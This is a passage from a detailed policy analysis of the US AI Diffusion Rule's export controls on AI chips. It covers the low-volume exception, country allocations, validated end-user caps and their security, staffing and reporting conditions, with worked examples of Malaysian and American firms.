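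The cloud company could make up the difference by spreading purchases over three years. Chips bought under a licence did not reduce a buyer's LPP allowance, so it could buy 1,699 more in each of 2025, 2026 and 2027, for a total of 5,097, which is just enough. It could also ask its government to seek a higher allocation. A full doubling would cover both large orders and leave room for another 44,848 H100s. Or it could apply for validated status, which came with a separate quota.

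A bank that applied later, seeking 6,000 H100s in 2026, would have received no licence, although it wanted about a sixth as many chips as the cloud company had received. Under LPP, it could have bought 3,398 by the end of 2027.

### The race for the quota

The order in which buyers get licences matters in the example because BIS had no other way of dividing the allocation. It did not reserve a share for hospitals or government departments, limit how much one buyer could take, or set criteria for choosing between applicants. Top-tier companies without validated status could also draw on the same allocation for their local data centres. A sensible buyer would therefore have applied early and asked for more than it immediately needed.

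Two rules gave BIS some protection against hoarding. The contract requirement stopped a company from reserving chips it had no supplier for, and the one-year licence stopped it from keeping a reservation until 2027. The contract requirement was the weaker of the two, since a buyer could make its order conditional on the licence and so risked little by ordering more than it needed. The dashboard might have made hoarding worse as the balance ran low, because a company that saw it falling would have had a reason to order sooner.

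A defender of the rule could reply that the scarcity was partly deliberate. BIS wrote that the allocations would "encourage such entities to meet the conditions to qualify" for validated status. Small buyers had LPP and large ones could apply for validation, so only buyers in between would have had to compete for the country's allocation. This reply is fair for the cloud company, which can spread the cost of guards, audits and security staff over 40,000 chips. It is less convincing for the bank, whose order is too big for LPP and perhaps too small to justify the expense. Scarcity would also have depended on the size of the country, since a handful of companies in India could have used up 50,000 H100s, while firms in Malta would have struggled to use that many.

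The lack of a limit per buyer could also have undermined the rule's purpose. BIS said the allocation would let middle-tier users develop "any AI models short of the frontier", which holds if many buyers share the chips. But one company could in principle have bought the whole allocation, which was enough to train a model of the controlled class, without meeting the full set of security conditions for a validated firm. BIS could have attached conditions to the licence or decided that the size of the order outweighed the presumption of approval, so the outcome would have depended on the reviewing officials' judgement.

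### Shell buyers

A smuggler could abuse LPP in a different way, by setting up several companies with no visible connection and having each of them buy up to the limit. Thirty such companies could have received more chips in one year than the country's allocation permitted in three, and their suppliers would not have needed a licence.

BIS had anticipated part of this. It counted purchases by ultimate parent, so openly related companies gained nothing by splitting an order. The ban on sales through distributors removed one common way to conceal a buyer, and a buyer that signed a false certificate risked penalties. These measures would not have stopped a buyer willing to conceal its owner and lie on the form.

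The certificate that BIS drafted also required little information. The buyer gave its name, a general description of the goods and a signature, but did not have to state who owned it or how many chips it was buying. BIS would have learned of large shipments from the advance notices, but a supplier could avoid giving notice by sending no more than 202 H100s at a time, which would spread a full year's allowance over nine shipments. A supplier could not check the buyer's running total, because only the buyer knew what other suppliers had sent. According to the preamble, the buyer would also certify that the new order would not take it over the limit. The certificate in the regulation omits that statement, so a buyer one chip below the limit could have signed truthfully and then ordered 1,000 more. The shipment would still have broken the rule, but the supplier might not have known.

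BIS described the LPP quantity as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". It is reasonable to treat 1,700 chips as too few to matter if the buyer is honest and keeps them, but a smuggler could collect 1,700 chips from each of thirty companies and combine them in another country.

LPP is easier to defend when compared with the earlier rules, under which a seller needed no licence to supply a shell company in Singapore or Malaysia. Under LPP, BIS would have received a signed certificate for every buyer and warning of most large shipments, and could have looked for companies that shared an address or director. It is uncertain whether BIS would have done so. It estimated that the entire rule would add only about 800 submissions, which seems low if exporters in every country were going to report small orders. BIS may not have planned for staff to read them all.

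The future of the LPP exception was in doubt once the Trump administration had promised to replace the framework. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed removing low-volume exceptions as one possible change under a new rule. BIS dropped LPP when it rescinded the framework in November 2026.

### A fixed cap and faster chips

Limits fixed in TPP cover fewer chips as buyers move to newer models. If the research institute in the example had wanted 1,500 of Nvidia's B200s instead of H100s, its order would have come to 54 million TPP, twice the LPP limit, and it would have had to compete with the telecoms and cloud companies for a share of the allocation.

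The cap allows a buyer fewer B200s than H100s, but the buyer loses no computing power, since each B200 does the work of more than two H100s. A cap counted in chips would have allowed more computing power with every new generation, and BIS would have had to keep cutting it. TPP is the right unit if the aim is to limit how much computing power a country can gather without security conditions.

But the amount that developers needed was rising too. BIS allowed for this by tying validated firms' quotas to the expected growth of the largest training clusters, so the quotas grew eightfold between the start of 2025 and 2027. The country allocation stayed at 790 million TPP. In the first quarter of 2025, that was more than the 633 million TPP quota of a single national validated firm. By 2027, it would have been less than a sixth of that firm's quota, and everyone else in the country would have had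 to share it.

BIS may have intended this as well, since companies have more reason to seek validation as the gap grows. It also promised to review the allocations for later years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. Those reviews would have helped buyers from 2028, but BIS did not commit to raising the figure before then. A company planning a data centre in 2025 would therefore have had to assume that its country would get only 790 million TPP.

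## Who could become a validated end user, and how many chips that allowed

A company that needed more chips than its country's allocation could supply had to apply to BIS to become a validated end user. Validated companies had their own quotas. For a middle-tier company, the quota would have reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in one country at the end of 2025 and 320,000 at the start of 2027. There is no public record of BIS ever giving a data centre this status.

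### From factories in China to data centres

BIS set up the validated end-user programme in June 2007, and its first users were factories. Each approval covered a list of goods for a named company at specific addresses. The approvals of October 2007 included the Chinese operations of Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, and a Boeing plant in Tianjin that makes composite parts. A General Electric engineering centre in Bangalore followed in 2009. Companies in China could use the goods only for civil purposes, while those in India could also use them for military ones.

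BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), in force from 2 October that year, extended the validated end-user (VEU) programme to data centres. BIS renamed the existing programme "General VEU" and kept it for China and India. The new Data Center VEU was for countries where advanced AI chips already needed a licence, such as the Gulf states, except those under a US arms embargo. It covered nearly everything on the US control list that a data centre needs, including networking equipment.

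The 2024 rule set no fixed limit on the number of chips. BIS planned to set conditions for each firm according to the risk, such as a promise not to supply computing power above set thresholds to countries of concern. It expected only about ten applications.

Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence everywhere. The validated end-user programme, designed for perhaps ten applicants, became the main way for the whole middle tier to get large numbers of chips. BIS added numerical limits and split validated end-user status into universal and national forms.

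### Who was eligible for which status

The main differences appear in BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the EAR that deals with applications.

| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible firms | Headquarters or ultimate parent in the top tier | Any firm not from Macau or Country Group D:5 |
| Where the firm could build | Anywhere except Macau and D:5 | One country per authorisation |
| Limit on chips | A share of the firm's own computing power | A fixed amount per company in each country |
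| To enter another country | Notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment | Apply again |

A middle-tier company could therefore seek only national status. A Malaysian company that wanted data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand needed three authorisations, while an American competitor needed one. A top-tier company could seek either status, and national status would often have been better for a small one because of the way BIS calculated the limits.

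The eligibility rules were loosely drafted in places. A firm qualified for universal status if either its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's was in the top tier. This covered the Polish subsidiary of an American company, as BIS presumably intended. Read literally, it also covered a London company with a parent in Abu Dhabi, even though that company could not have used the licence exception for top-tier buyers. The company might have gained little from universal status, because the limits counted the whole group's chips. If the parent kept most of its chips in the UAE, the group would have been over the limit from the start.

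The test for national status had a similar weakness, because one provision admitted firms "located in" an eligible country, which could include the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. That subsidiary would still have failed, because BIS separately required a validated firm to be free of ownership, control or influence from an embargoed country or Macau.

It is less clear whether a Malaysian company could have used national status to build in Germany, and BIS never had to decide. The provision on destinations allowed national firms to build anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but the application guidelines called for a plan to meet BIS's standards in a country outside the top tier.

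### The cap for a national firm

BIS set the national cap for three years in advance. The table converts it into H100s and B200s.

| Period | Cap per company in one country (TPP) | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 | about 17,600 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | about 60,000 | about 26,400 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | about 80,000 | about 35,200 |
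| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | about 100,000 | about 44,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | about 120,000 | about 52,800 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | about 170,000 | about 74,700 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | about 220,000 | about 96,700 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | about 270,000 | about 118,700 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 | about 140,700 |

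Each figure is the most a company could have in place during that period. A company that had filled its cap at the end of 2025 could have added only about 20,000 H100s in the next quarter, not another 120,000. As with the country allocation, chips the company lost or resold stopped counting toward the cap.

BIS tied the figures to the expected growth of the largest training clusters, and wanted a national firm to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind. Shifting the figures a year earlier therefore gives a rough idea of BIS's forecast for a leading training cluster, which was about 120,000 H100s at the beginning of 2025 and 320,000 at the beginning of 2026.

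The published schedule did not raise the cap during 2027. By the last quarter of that year, a national firm would have been limited to what BIS thought a leading cluster needed 21 months earlier. BIS could have corrected this in its annual reviews from 2028, but middle-tier firms would still have fallen further behind in the schedule's final year.

The cap also fit its purpose poorly because it covered all of a company's advanced chips in a country, not only its largest cluster. Cloud companies use many of their chips to run finished models for customers. A company that had 320,000 H100s and used half of them this way would have 160,000 left for training, which would put it more than a generation behind.

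In another respect, the cap was generous, because it applied to each national firm separately and BIS did not limit how many such firms a country could have. Three in Malaysia could have held 960,000 H100s together in 2027, while all the buyers without validated status shared an allocation worth about 50,000. The size limit could not by itself have kept a middle-tier country a generation behind, since three firms could have rented their chips to one developer. To cover this risk, BIS required that, unless it gave permission, a validated firm not train a model subject to the control on model weights in a middle-tier country, or rent out chips for a middle-tier developer to do so.

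The cloud company in the previous section's example wanted 40,000 H100s in the second half of 2025 but could get licences for only 34,924. With national validated end-user status in the fourth quarter, it could have held about 100,000. BIS described the cap as a limit on the installed base, so the company's existing chips presumably counted towards it, leaving room for about 65,000 more.

Its departure might also have helped the bank that found the country's allocation used up. In its published answers, BIS gave the example of a company that first buys under licences and then becomes a national validated firm, after which its chips "no longer count against the country TPP allocation". It is unclear whether this included chips the company had already bought. If it did, the country would have got back almost 35,000 H100s' worth of its allocation, but if it meant only new purchases, the bank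 would still have been refused.

### The limits for a universal firm

Universal firms had no fixed cap. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* limited the share of a firm's AI computing power that it could place abroad, counting all the controlled chips owned by the firm, its parents and its subsidiaries. A universal firm could have:

- at most 7 per cent of its computing power in any one country outside the top tier;
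- at most 25 per cent in all such countries together;
- if it was headquartered in the United States, at most 50 per cent outside the United States.

The first two limits allowed a firm to place 7 per cent in each of three middle-tier countries and another 4 per cent in a fourth. An American firm that used its full 25 per cent in the middle tier could put only another 25 per cent in top-tier countries outside the United States.

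The chips abroad are part of the total, which slightly changes the sum. If a firm has *H* chips elsewhere and wants to place *x* in Malaysia, the limit is:

x ≤ 0.07 × (H + x), or x ≤ 0.075 × H

A universal firm therefore needed a little more than 13 H100s in other countries for each one it had in Malaysia. The German company in the earlier example, which wanted 10,000 H100s for a Malaysian data centre, would have needed about 133,000 elsewhere. If it had only 20,000, all in Germany, universal status allowed it about 1,500 in Malaysia, fewer than it could have received in one year under the low-volume exception. It would have done better to apply for national status in Malaysia, which had a cap of 80,000 to 100,000 in the second half of 2025.

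Holding both forms of validated end-user status would probably not have let a firm avoid the share limits, because those limits applied to any firm "with UVEU status" and counted all its computing power, regardless of which authorisation covered the chips.

### An American and a Malaysian company compared

Suppose an American cloud company owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2025 and 3 million in 2027. These totals are hypothetical, but the limits come from the rule. A Malaysian competitor has national validated end-user status only in Malaysia.

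| H100s allowed | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| American company, in Malaysia | 70,000 | 210,000 |
| American company, in all middle-tier countries | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| American company, outside the United States | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | about 100,000 | about 320,000 |

The Malaysian company could have had more chips in Malaysia than the American one in both periods. To match it, the American company would have needed about 1.4 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million in 2027.

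The two limits had different aims, which explains this apparent oddity in a framework that otherwise favoured top-tier firms. The national cap was meant to keep each middle-tier firm a generation behind. BIS wanted the share limits to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, and a firm that already owned a million H100s was among those most able to build a leading cluster elsewhere. The American company's limit also rose as it grew. Every 100 chips it added at home allowed it about seven more in Malaysia, and this allowance had no end date.

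The comparison also assumes that the Malaysian company could find the money, electricity and customers for 100,000 chips within a year. Few companies in the middle tier could have done so, and most would have run short of one of these before reaching the cap. But a share limit affected an American company from its first data centre abroad.

A company's limit could have tightened even if it built nothing new abroad. Suppose the American company has filled its limit of 70,000 chips in Malaysia and then retires 200,000 old chips in the United States. Its total falls to 800,000, and its Malaysian share rises to 8.75 per cent. BIS worded the limit as a ban on transferring or installing more than 7 per cent, so the company may not have broken the rule by retiring chips at home. But it would have had to stop sending chips to Malaysia until its total recovered. BIS would have checked the 50 per cent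 limit twice a year, on the reporting dates of 1 February and 1 August.

### Who had to apply, and with what

Many data centres involve several companies. One may own the building, another the chips, and a third may run the machines and deal with customers. BIS required the owner of the chips to apply. If a different company operated them, that company needed validated status too. The owner of the building did not need it, but the applicant had to name any other company whose help it needed to meet the conditions, and get that company's signed commitment.

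The preamble to BIS's AI Diffusion Rule and the regulation itself differ on which type of VEU authorisation a company needed to operate chips owned by another company. The preamble required only that both companies have a VEU authorisation, while the regulation required the operator to hold the same type as the owner. Under the regulation's wording, an American company with universal status could not have hired a Malaysian company to run its chips in Kuala Lumpur, because no Malaysian-owned company could obtain universal status. An American operator with universal status would also have needed a national authorisation to run chips owned by a Malaysian investor. Joint ventures between local investors and foreign cloud companies would have had to resolve which requirement applied before ordering chips.

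The application took the form of a request for an advisory opinion, the procedure BIS uses to answer questions about its rules. For either form of status, the applicant had to supply:

- its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any links with governments or armed forces;
- the address of each site, the goods it wanted and why the data centre needed them;
- any business with companies on US restricted-party lists or with the governments and armed forces of embargoed countries;
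- its security, record-keeping and export-compliance plans;
- a signed statement accepting the conditions, including inspections by US officials.

A national applicant also had to list its current and potential customers and explain how it could show that the chips had not left the country. In the 2024 rule, BIS had required a customer list from every data-centre applicant. It dropped that requirement for universal firms in January 2025, so American cloud companies did not have to name their clients.

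National applicants faced more uncertainty about the terms than universal applicants. BIS promised not to ask universal firms for anything beyond the published guidelines when it first approved them, but it reserved the right to add requirements for national firms according to the country's risks. It could also impose new conditions on universal firms later, when they entered another country.

### The part played by governments

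A middle-tier company could not have obtained national status on its own. In the 2024 rule, BIS required the host country's government to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances about the safe use of the chips. The 2025 provisions were less consistent. One provided that the United States "may" seek assurances from the government of the country where the firm wanted to operate, but the guidelines made a middle-tier company eligible for national status only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement" between its own government and the United States.

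For a Malaysian company building in Malaysia, the two provisions both concerned the Malaysian government, and the cautious reading was that an agreement had to come first. A Polish company building in Malaysia needed an arrangement between Poland and the United States, and BIS might also have asked for assurances from Malaysia. Companies from top-tier countries did not need an arrangement between their own government and the United States.

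The need for an agreement put middle-tier companies at a disadvantage not shown in the table of caps. A company could prepare its security plans and customer list in a few months, but it could not make its government negotiate. If either government ended the arrangement, the company could lose its status through no fault of its own. A universal firm could have lost its permission to operate in that country for the same reason, but it would have kept its status elsewhere.

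### The committee and its vote

The End-User Review Committee decided on applications. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, other agencies. BIS had used the same procedure for factories since June 2007.

The committee had to agree unanimously to grant the status or to add goods to an existing approval, but it needed only a majority to revoke the status or remove goods. A single department could therefore block an application that the other three supported, but it could not stop them from revoking a firm's status. An agency that disagreed with the outcome could appeal to a more senior interagency body, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, but the procedure gave applicants no similar right.

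The committee had 30 days to decide after all its members received a complete application. The 30 days did not include time spent waiting for more information from the applicant or any negotiations between governments, so a difficult case was likely to take at least that long.

A refusal did not create any new licence requirement, and the refused company could still ask its suppliers to apply for ordinary licences. The committee could also consider companies that the US government had proposed, and those companies were free to decline.

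If the committee agreed, BIS would send the company a letter setting out the permitted goods and the conditions, and add the company to a public list in the regulations. The company could show suppliers the letter until the list was updated. Before the first shipment, each supplier had to get a certificate from the company about its use of the goods.

A firm had to tell BIS promptly about any important change in the information it had given. A universal firm had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips arrived at a new site and 60 days before moving chips between countries. On paper, a national firm's new application could have been faster than the 180 days, since the committee had only 30 days to decide. But the national firm could be refused, and it might have to wait for a government agreement before applying.

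### No data centre on the list

As of 17 May 2026, BIS listed five validated companies: the Chinese operations of AMD, Applied Materials, Boeing and Lam Research, and General Electric's centre in India. All five held General VEU status for factories, laboratories or service depots, and none had been added recently. BIS had amended the list twice since creating the Data Center VEU, but the list included no data centres after either amendment.

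This is strong, though not quite conclusive, evidence that no data-centre authorisation was in use by then. A company could have held an approval letter before BIS updated the list, but the regulation allowed shipments only to listed companies, and a delay of many months would be hard to explain. No grant after May 2026 is publicly known either. BIS does not publish pending applications, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies applied.

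To prepare for shipments, the government announced separate codes in the export filing system for universal and national validated end users in a notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. But most potential applicants, such as Malaysian and Polish companies, never needed the status, because the Commerce Department abandoned the rule before they had to comply with its licence requirement.

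That explanation does not apply to the Gulf. Suppliers to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences after May 2025, so companies there had a reason to want validated status. They also had a way to apply for it, at least formally, because the Data Center VEU provisions were still in the regulations in August 2026. The US government instead used individual licences and agreements with the Emirati and Saudi governments.

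### What happened to Samsung and SK hynix

No data centre held the status, so the best evidence of how safe it would have been from withdrawal comes from chip factories. Samsung and SK hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, had General VEU status covering American chipmaking equipment for their plants in Xi'an and Wuxi, China. In August 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would end the arrangement, and BIS made the removal effective on 31 December.

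The department described the status as a loophole for foreign-owned chip plants in China and did not present its removal as a punishment for breaking the conditions. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand or upgrade them. The two companies then received annual licences. Their plants stayed open, but each now depends on a licence that the US government can narrow or refuse to renew every year.

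A validated data-centre firm could have faced the same kind of decision. The regulation allowed a firm's status to be revised, suspended or revoked, "entirely or in part", and did not limit this to firms that had broken their conditions. A majority of the same committee could have removed the status. Coming from a friendly country was no protection, since South Korea was in the top tier.

The comparison is limited because the factories were in China, where the US had been tightening its policy on chipmaking for years. A data centre in Malaysia or Poland would have raised different concerns, and officials might have had less reason to change their minds. The annual licences suggest that the US government was unwilling to shut down plants that its allies' companies had already built.

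However, permission to keep running would have helped a data centre less than it helped a factory. A national firm might have built halls and power lines in 2025 for the 320,000 H100s it expected to be allowed in 2027. If BIS had revoked its status when it had 100,000, the firm could perhaps have kept using those, but its suppliers would have needed licences for the rest. Those licences would have counted against the country allocation of about 50,000.

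## What a validated firm had to prove, build and report

A company with validated status had to keep meeting the conditions for it. BIS set these out in the 19 paragraphs of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, which also limited where universal firms could put their chips. The conditions covered a company's owners, suppliers, buildings, computers, staff and customers, and most applied equally to universal and national firms. An applicant could support most of its case with written plans and a signed certificate. For cybersecurity, it also needed a yearly attestation from an outside auditor.

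BIS delayed compliance with three paragraphs until 15 January 2026, eight months after the date for the rest: paragraph 14 (buildings and general cybersecurity), paragraph 15 (AI-specific cybersecurity) and paragraph 18 (staff). Until then, an applicant only had to certify that it would comply by that date. In principle, a national firm could have filled its quota of about 100,000 H100s in late 2025, before all its guards, audits and staff checks were in place. BIS could have prevented this case by case, because it reserved the right to impose further requirements on national firms.

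No data centre is known to have held the status, so one can only infer from the text how strictly BIS would have applied these terms.

### Owners, partners and investments

For paragraph 13's ban on ownership, control or influence from the restricted tier, BIS borrowed the test used for American defence contractors that handle classified information. It would also have considered the firm's finances, its managers' links to restricted countries, any past violations and the security agreements between the governments involved. BIS did not name a percentage of Chinese shareholding at which a firm would fail.

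Paragraph 3 separately required the firm to report any stakes that companies from the restricted tier held in it, and any debts it owed them. BIS exempted investments below 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower, but only if the firm's shares traded mainly on an exchange in a top-tier country. A company listed in Kuala Lumpur therefore had to find and report a Chinese fund's $500,000 holding that a company listed in New York could ignore. BIS presumably expected to tolerate some of these stakes, since firms had to disclose them but not necessarily remove them.

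Paragraph 2 barred ties to "military end users" and "military-intelligence end users", including research agreements and joint activities. It covered the firm's parents and subsidiaries, and their staff in their professional roles. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) pointed out that BIS had used the general definitions of these terms, which are not limited to the forces of embargoed countries. Under those definitions, a Malaysian telecoms company would have failed for doing joint research with the Malaysian army, and an American cloud company for doing it with the Pentagon. BIS almost certainly did not mean to exclude the US military's own partners, so it would have had to read the paragraph more narrowly in practice. But a Malaysian applicant could not know whether BIS would read it as narrowly in its case.

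The furthest-reaching duty covered investments, even those unrelated to the data centre. The US Treasury restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. Paragraph 3 required a validated firm, its parents and its subsidiaries to follow those restrictions as if they were American companies. If a Malaysian conglomerate owned a validated data centre, its venture-capital arm might have had to turn down a stake in a Chinese AI developer. The group could not have protected itself by failing to ask questions. Hughes Hubbard & Reed stressed that under the Treasury rule a company can be treated as knowing a fact if it was aware of a "high probability" that it was true.

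Paragraph 1 was easier for newcomers to meet because a firm could show either a record of good security, export compliance and respect for human rights or a credible plan for achieving them.

### Suppliers and shipments

Paragraph 3 also required a firm to show that it had eliminated "supply chain dependencies" on advanced AI chips and advanced networking equipment made by companies headquartered in the restricted tier. The same requirement applied to anything on the security blacklist kept by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator. That list includes equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The firm also had to obey any prohibitions the Commerce Department issued under its separate programme on risky foreign technology.

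Paragraph 3 still allowed some Chinese equipment, such as a cooling unit from an unlisted Chinese manufacturer. It apparently also allowed a network switch that an American company had assembled in China, since the test was where the maker had its headquarters. But the application instructions in BIS's Part 748 asked for a plan to "limit PRC-origin equipment", which suggests that the place of manufacture mattered. They also used "limit" where paragraph 3 used "eliminated". BIS did not define a dependency, so a firm with a few old Huawei switches in its offices could have argued that it did not depend on them.

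Paragraph 16 required the firm and its supplier to agree on a shipment plan that included vetted carriers, an unbroken record of who held the chips, protection against tampering and a count on arrival. The firm had 30 days to report a theft, which could have given smugglers a month's head start. Paragraph 17 required a procedure for disposing of worn-out chips in a way BIS could verify. The firm needed separate permission to sell or pass on chips to another company.

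### Buildings and cybersecurity

Paragraph 14, which created most of the construction and auditing work, required data centres to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services. FedRAMP is the programme through which American agencies check the security of the cloud services they use. Its High baseline has several hundred controls, covering matters such as who can log in, how staff respond to a break-in and how quickly a service can recover. The controls come from NIST 800-53, a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

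BIS added nine more controls from the same catalogue, including round-the-clock guards, a security operations centre and tests in which hired specialists try to break into the building. It also set these physical requirements:

- no windows in the core server areas;
- either a roving guard patrol at all hours or perimeter sensors with a response within 15 minutes;
- compliance with three sections of a US Defense Department building manual, written for rooms where staff handle classified intelligence;
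- hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering.

A developer could have designed these into a new building fairly easily. The owner of an existing building, especially a landlord with other tenants, might have had to rebuild parts of it.

A firm needed an annual attestation from an auditor that the FedRAMP office recognised and that had already taken a cloud provider through certification at the High level. The firm did not have to hold a FedRAMP certificate itself or sell cloud services to the US government. Paragraph 14 did not allow for a certificate under a European or Malaysian standard instead, even if its controls were similar.

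The firm had to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", a requirement it probably could not meet in full. BIS did not specify who might do the seizing, and although a company can protect itself against robbers, it cannot lawfully keep out its own country's police when they have a court order.

### Protecting model weights

In paragraph 15, BIS required every validated firm to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely and related recommendations from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The firm also had to keep logs of how customers used its systems. Stricter requirements applied to model weights covered by the rule's new export control, broadly those of the most powerful closed models.

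Firms had to keep those weights on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data. BIS also required them to work out how fast each connection legitimately needed to send data, and to block anything faster. This is because an intruder who reaches a model's weights still has to copy a very large file to the outside, and may try to hide it in ordinary traffic. If the weights could leak out through a connection within six months at the permitted rate, the firm had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully tested interface, such as one that only returns a model's answers.

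The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, take up two terabytes. Sending them in six months requires about 127 kilobytes per second. Several hundred people reading a chatbot's replies at the same time would use more than that, so nearly every commercial service would have needed the narrow interface.

BIS (2025) justified this level of protection on the grounds that weights are easy to copy and would be difficult to stop from spreading after one leak. Having the weights would also make it easier for a thief to remove the safeguards that developers build into a model.

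Many middle-tier firms would never have held the controlled weights that these rules protected. Outside the top tier, paragraph 8 allowed a validated firm to store such weights only in a facility that a top-tier company owned or operated. A data centre in Kuala Lumpur owned and run by Malaysians could not have held them even if it met every security requirement, although an American company's data centre in the same city could have. The Malaysian firm could still have run models that fell outside the control, such as open-weight ones.

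### Vetting staff

Paragraph 18 required a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, and a programme for spotting employees who might commit theft or sabotage. The firm had to check anyone allowed inside without an escort against US sanctions lists. It was not to consider for such access anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a restricted-tier country, or for a company on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to extra export restrictions. People who had worked for any other company headquartered in the restricted tier needed additional checks on their continuing ties.

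The exclusion had no time limit, so a Malaysian engineer who had spent a year at Huawei, which is on the Entity List, could not have entered the server halls alone even ten years later. These rules depended on past employers, not nationality, so a Chinese citizen who had only worked for Malaysian companies was not automatically excluded. For senior managers, BIS would also have looked at links to nationals of restricted countries.

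This could have been one of the harder conditions to meet in Malaysia and Singapore, where many engineers have worked for Chinese technology companies. A firm could have kept these engineers by having them escorted, but that would have taken up a second employee's time on every visit.

### Customers and what they could run

Paragraph 7 required BIS's permission to train controlled models outside the top tier or for companies from outside it. This was much narrower than a ban on Chinese customers. Renting chips to run a finished model was expressly allowed, and BIS promised not to restrict this unless it put equivalent limits on data centres in the United States. A company from Shenzhen could have run its chatbot in a validated data centre in Malaysia, and the paragraph did not stop it from training a smaller model there.

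An operator could have checked most customers by arithmetic. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a customer would need about 8,000 H100s for a full year to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a controlled model. Someone renting 500 would need 16 years. But the ban covered training a model "in whole or in part", so this check could miss a developer who did a quarter of the work in Malaysia and the rest elsewhere. The Malaysian operator would see only a modest job.

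Paragraph 9 made the firm responsible for ensuring that nobody used its chips for weapons programmes, for restricted-tier armed forces or intelligence agencies, or for human rights abuses. BIS's examples of such abuses were censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive collection of genetic data. It did not explain how a cloud company should detect prohibited uses. Customers often encrypt their data, and a facial recognition program for a shop looks much like one for a secret police force.

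BIS also reduced what firms had to report. In the October 2024 version of the programme, it wanted twice-yearly reports on how customers were using the computing power. Three months later it required only a list of current customers, and only from national firms. This probably relieved cloud companies worried about confidentiality, but it left BIS less able to check compliance with the limits on use.

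### Counting chips, filing reports and admitting inspectors

Validated firms would have filed four reports a year on two overlapping schedules. The main provision on validated end users required them to send BIS an inventory, with delivery dates, every 15 January and 15 July. Paragraph 10 of the supplement required them to account for the chips at each facility, including those of their parents and subsidiaries, every 1 February and 1 August. This second report also covered chips they had lost, damaged, moved or resold.

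Paragraph 10 appears to have contained a mistake. Firms had to report the chips installed in all countries "except" Macau, the D:5 countries and "countries not listed" in the top tier. Read literally, this left out the entire middle tier, where BIS most needed a count. But the same paragraph also required a "complete" accounting and a breakdown of total computing power that included the middle tier, so a sensible firm would have reported those chips anyway.

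To check that chips had not left the country, BIS suggested that national firms measure "ping times", the delay before a machine responds to a signal from a secure server nearby. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return. A chip in the same city as the server could respond in one or two milliseconds. The test works only if the response comes from the chip itself, because a smuggler could leave a cheap computer behind to respond in its place.

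Firms had to keep their records for five years, tell BIS whenever they failed to meet a requirement, and admit American officials for on-site reviews on request. BIS did not set a minimum number of visits or explain what would happen if the host government objected to them. It may have expected to settle that question in an agreement with the government. A firm that broke the terms could lose its status in one country or worldwide and face the usual penalties for export violations.

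### A Malaysian operator with 20,000 H100s

Suppose a Malaysian company wants 20,000 H100s for an existing data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. Its parent group is listed in Kuala Lumpur, and a Chinese fund owns 3 per cent of the group. The order comes to about 316 million TPP, half the smallest quota for a national firm, so its size is not an obstacle.

| | At present | Change needed | Still uncertain |
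|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Chinese fund holds 3 per cent of the parent | Report this stake and any other held by a restricted-tier company | Whether BIS would treat 3 per cent as influence |
| Investments | Parent buys stakes in Chinese AI start-ups | Follow the US Treasury's restrictions across the group | Whether it would have to disclose or unwind older deals |
| Network | Huawei switches | Replace them | Whether this includes switches in the offices |
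| Cooling | Units from an unlisted Chinese maker | Probably none | Whether the Commerce Department would later ban them |
| Building | Windows in one server hall; guards in the daytime | Block the windows and provide security at all hours | Whether the walls meet the Defense Department manual |
| Staff | Two engineers used to work for Huawei | Escort them in the data centre | Whether they could keep remote access to its systems |

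The operator also has three Chinese customers. The first, a games company, rents chips to run chatbots, which paragraph 7 allowed. The second, an AI developer, wants most of the data centre for a training run. With all 20,000 chips, it could reach the threshold for a controlled model in about five months, so the operator would have to cap the size of the job or get permission from BIS. The third is a research institute that works for the Chinese military, and the operator would have to end that contract.

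The operator could lawfully keep the first two customers, but a cautious one might have dropped both before applying. The application had to name all current and potential customers, and any one of the four departments on the End-User Review Committee could block it. An official who disliked the idea of Chinese developers using American chips in Johor did not need to show that paragraph 7 prohibited it.

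An officer with authority to bind the company would have had to sign its statement accepting the conditions, including inspections. The company would also have depended on parties outside its control. If it rented its building or hired another firm to guard it, BIS could require written assurances from the landlord or the security firm. A FedRAMP-recognised auditor had to attest to the company's cybersecurity each year. On the cautious reading of the rules, the Malaysian government also needed an arrangement with the United States, and BIS had not published a model for one.

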